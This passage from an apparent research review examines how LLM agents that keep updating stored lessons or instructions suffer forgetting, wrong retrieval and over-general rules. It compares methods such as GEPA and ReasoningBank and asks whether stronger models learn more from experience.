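GEPA learned the most and did the most harm, because every change to its instructions applied to every later task. ReasoningBank learned about half as much and did less than half the harm. Chen and colleagues describe this as trading stability for plasticity, but Meta-Harness does not fit the pattern well, since it learned less than ReasoningBank and still did slightly more harm.

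The clearest failure came when two kinds of task looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In the first block, users left out information, so the agent had to ask for it. In the second, users made similar requests of the same software but supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. After the first block, GEPA asked in 30 percent of the first kind of task, up from about 5 percent. After the second block, it asked in only 11 percent of them, and its improvement on them fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

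ReasoningBank kept the old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. After both blocks, 52 percent of its retrievals for the first kind of task returned a lesson from the second, and its improvement fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. Requests were as similar between the two kinds of task as within each kind, so a stricter similarity threshold could not have separated them. The program also supplied the nearest lesson even when none was relevant, so agents that had worked only with databases received database advice for unrelated tasks.

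Lessons can also be too specific for the tasks the agent applies them to. After two blocks of database work, GEPA's instructions were to explore the data before acting. On the later tasks with missing information, this made the agent look things up when it should have asked the user, and accuracy fell 6.8 points below the starting level. GEPA then condensed seven sections of database rules into a single section less than a third as long, and an earlier gain of 4 points on one database disappeared.

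Shuffling the tasks prevents forgetting in ordinary network training, but it did not solve the problem here. When Chen and colleagues mixed all four kinds of task in the longest stream, GEPA's final improvement fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, as competing rules displaced one another in the same instructions.

Constantly rewriting stored lessons can lower an agent's performance. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents that updated their lessons as experience arrived scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that drew lessons from all of it at once. The paper proposes keeping the original problems and solutions in one store and the general lessons in another, following the theory of complementary learning systems.

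Some agents in *Continual Learning Bench* kept early mistaken beliefs about a database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Others changed their conclusions too easily. One agent had to predict furniture sales five years ahead and received a single overall score after each round. After scoring 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated sales of king-size beds in New York, so it forecast flat sales. When the next score was 0.936, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16 percent a year.

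An agent can also fail to use relevant notes. In the survival task, one agent reached its fifteenth study with evidence from several earlier ones. The new study lacked the measurements that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups, so the agent needed the earlier evidence to make its estimates. It dismissed those groups as belonging to another study and gave the same answer for all 28.

One remedy is to store lessons for different kinds of tasks separately. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair. The program tested each proposed lesson before storing it, then retrieved it only for the same family of tasks. In 27 pairs of runs, this scored 0.063 higher than one shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory, so updating a shared memory was slightly worse than never updating it. But as with stored masks and network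 columns, the method depends on something identifying the kind of task.

### Do stronger models learn more from their records?

*When Memories Get Good* predicted that more intelligent models would write and use better notes. None of the results above comes from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so we can't tell from them whether the newest models still fail in these ways.

Among older models, the more capable ones did not reliably gain more from experience. With the full history in context, Asawa and colleagues measured a gain of 16.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 6.2 percent for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5 percent, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 percent. These comparisons cover only six tasks, and the gain formula adjusts for a stronger model's higher starting point.

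*Continual Learning Exam* tested three successive versions of Gemini Flash with the same harness. With feedback and revision, version 3.6 passed 23.5 percent of levels, version 3.7 passed 33.7 percent and version 3.8 passed 30.7 percent. Without a comparison run in which memory was wiped, the results don't show how much of the rise or the later fall came from learning. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of testing to machine-learning research. Its agents propose ideas, write code and run experiments under a fixed budget. It measures how records of earlier projects change an agent's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result.
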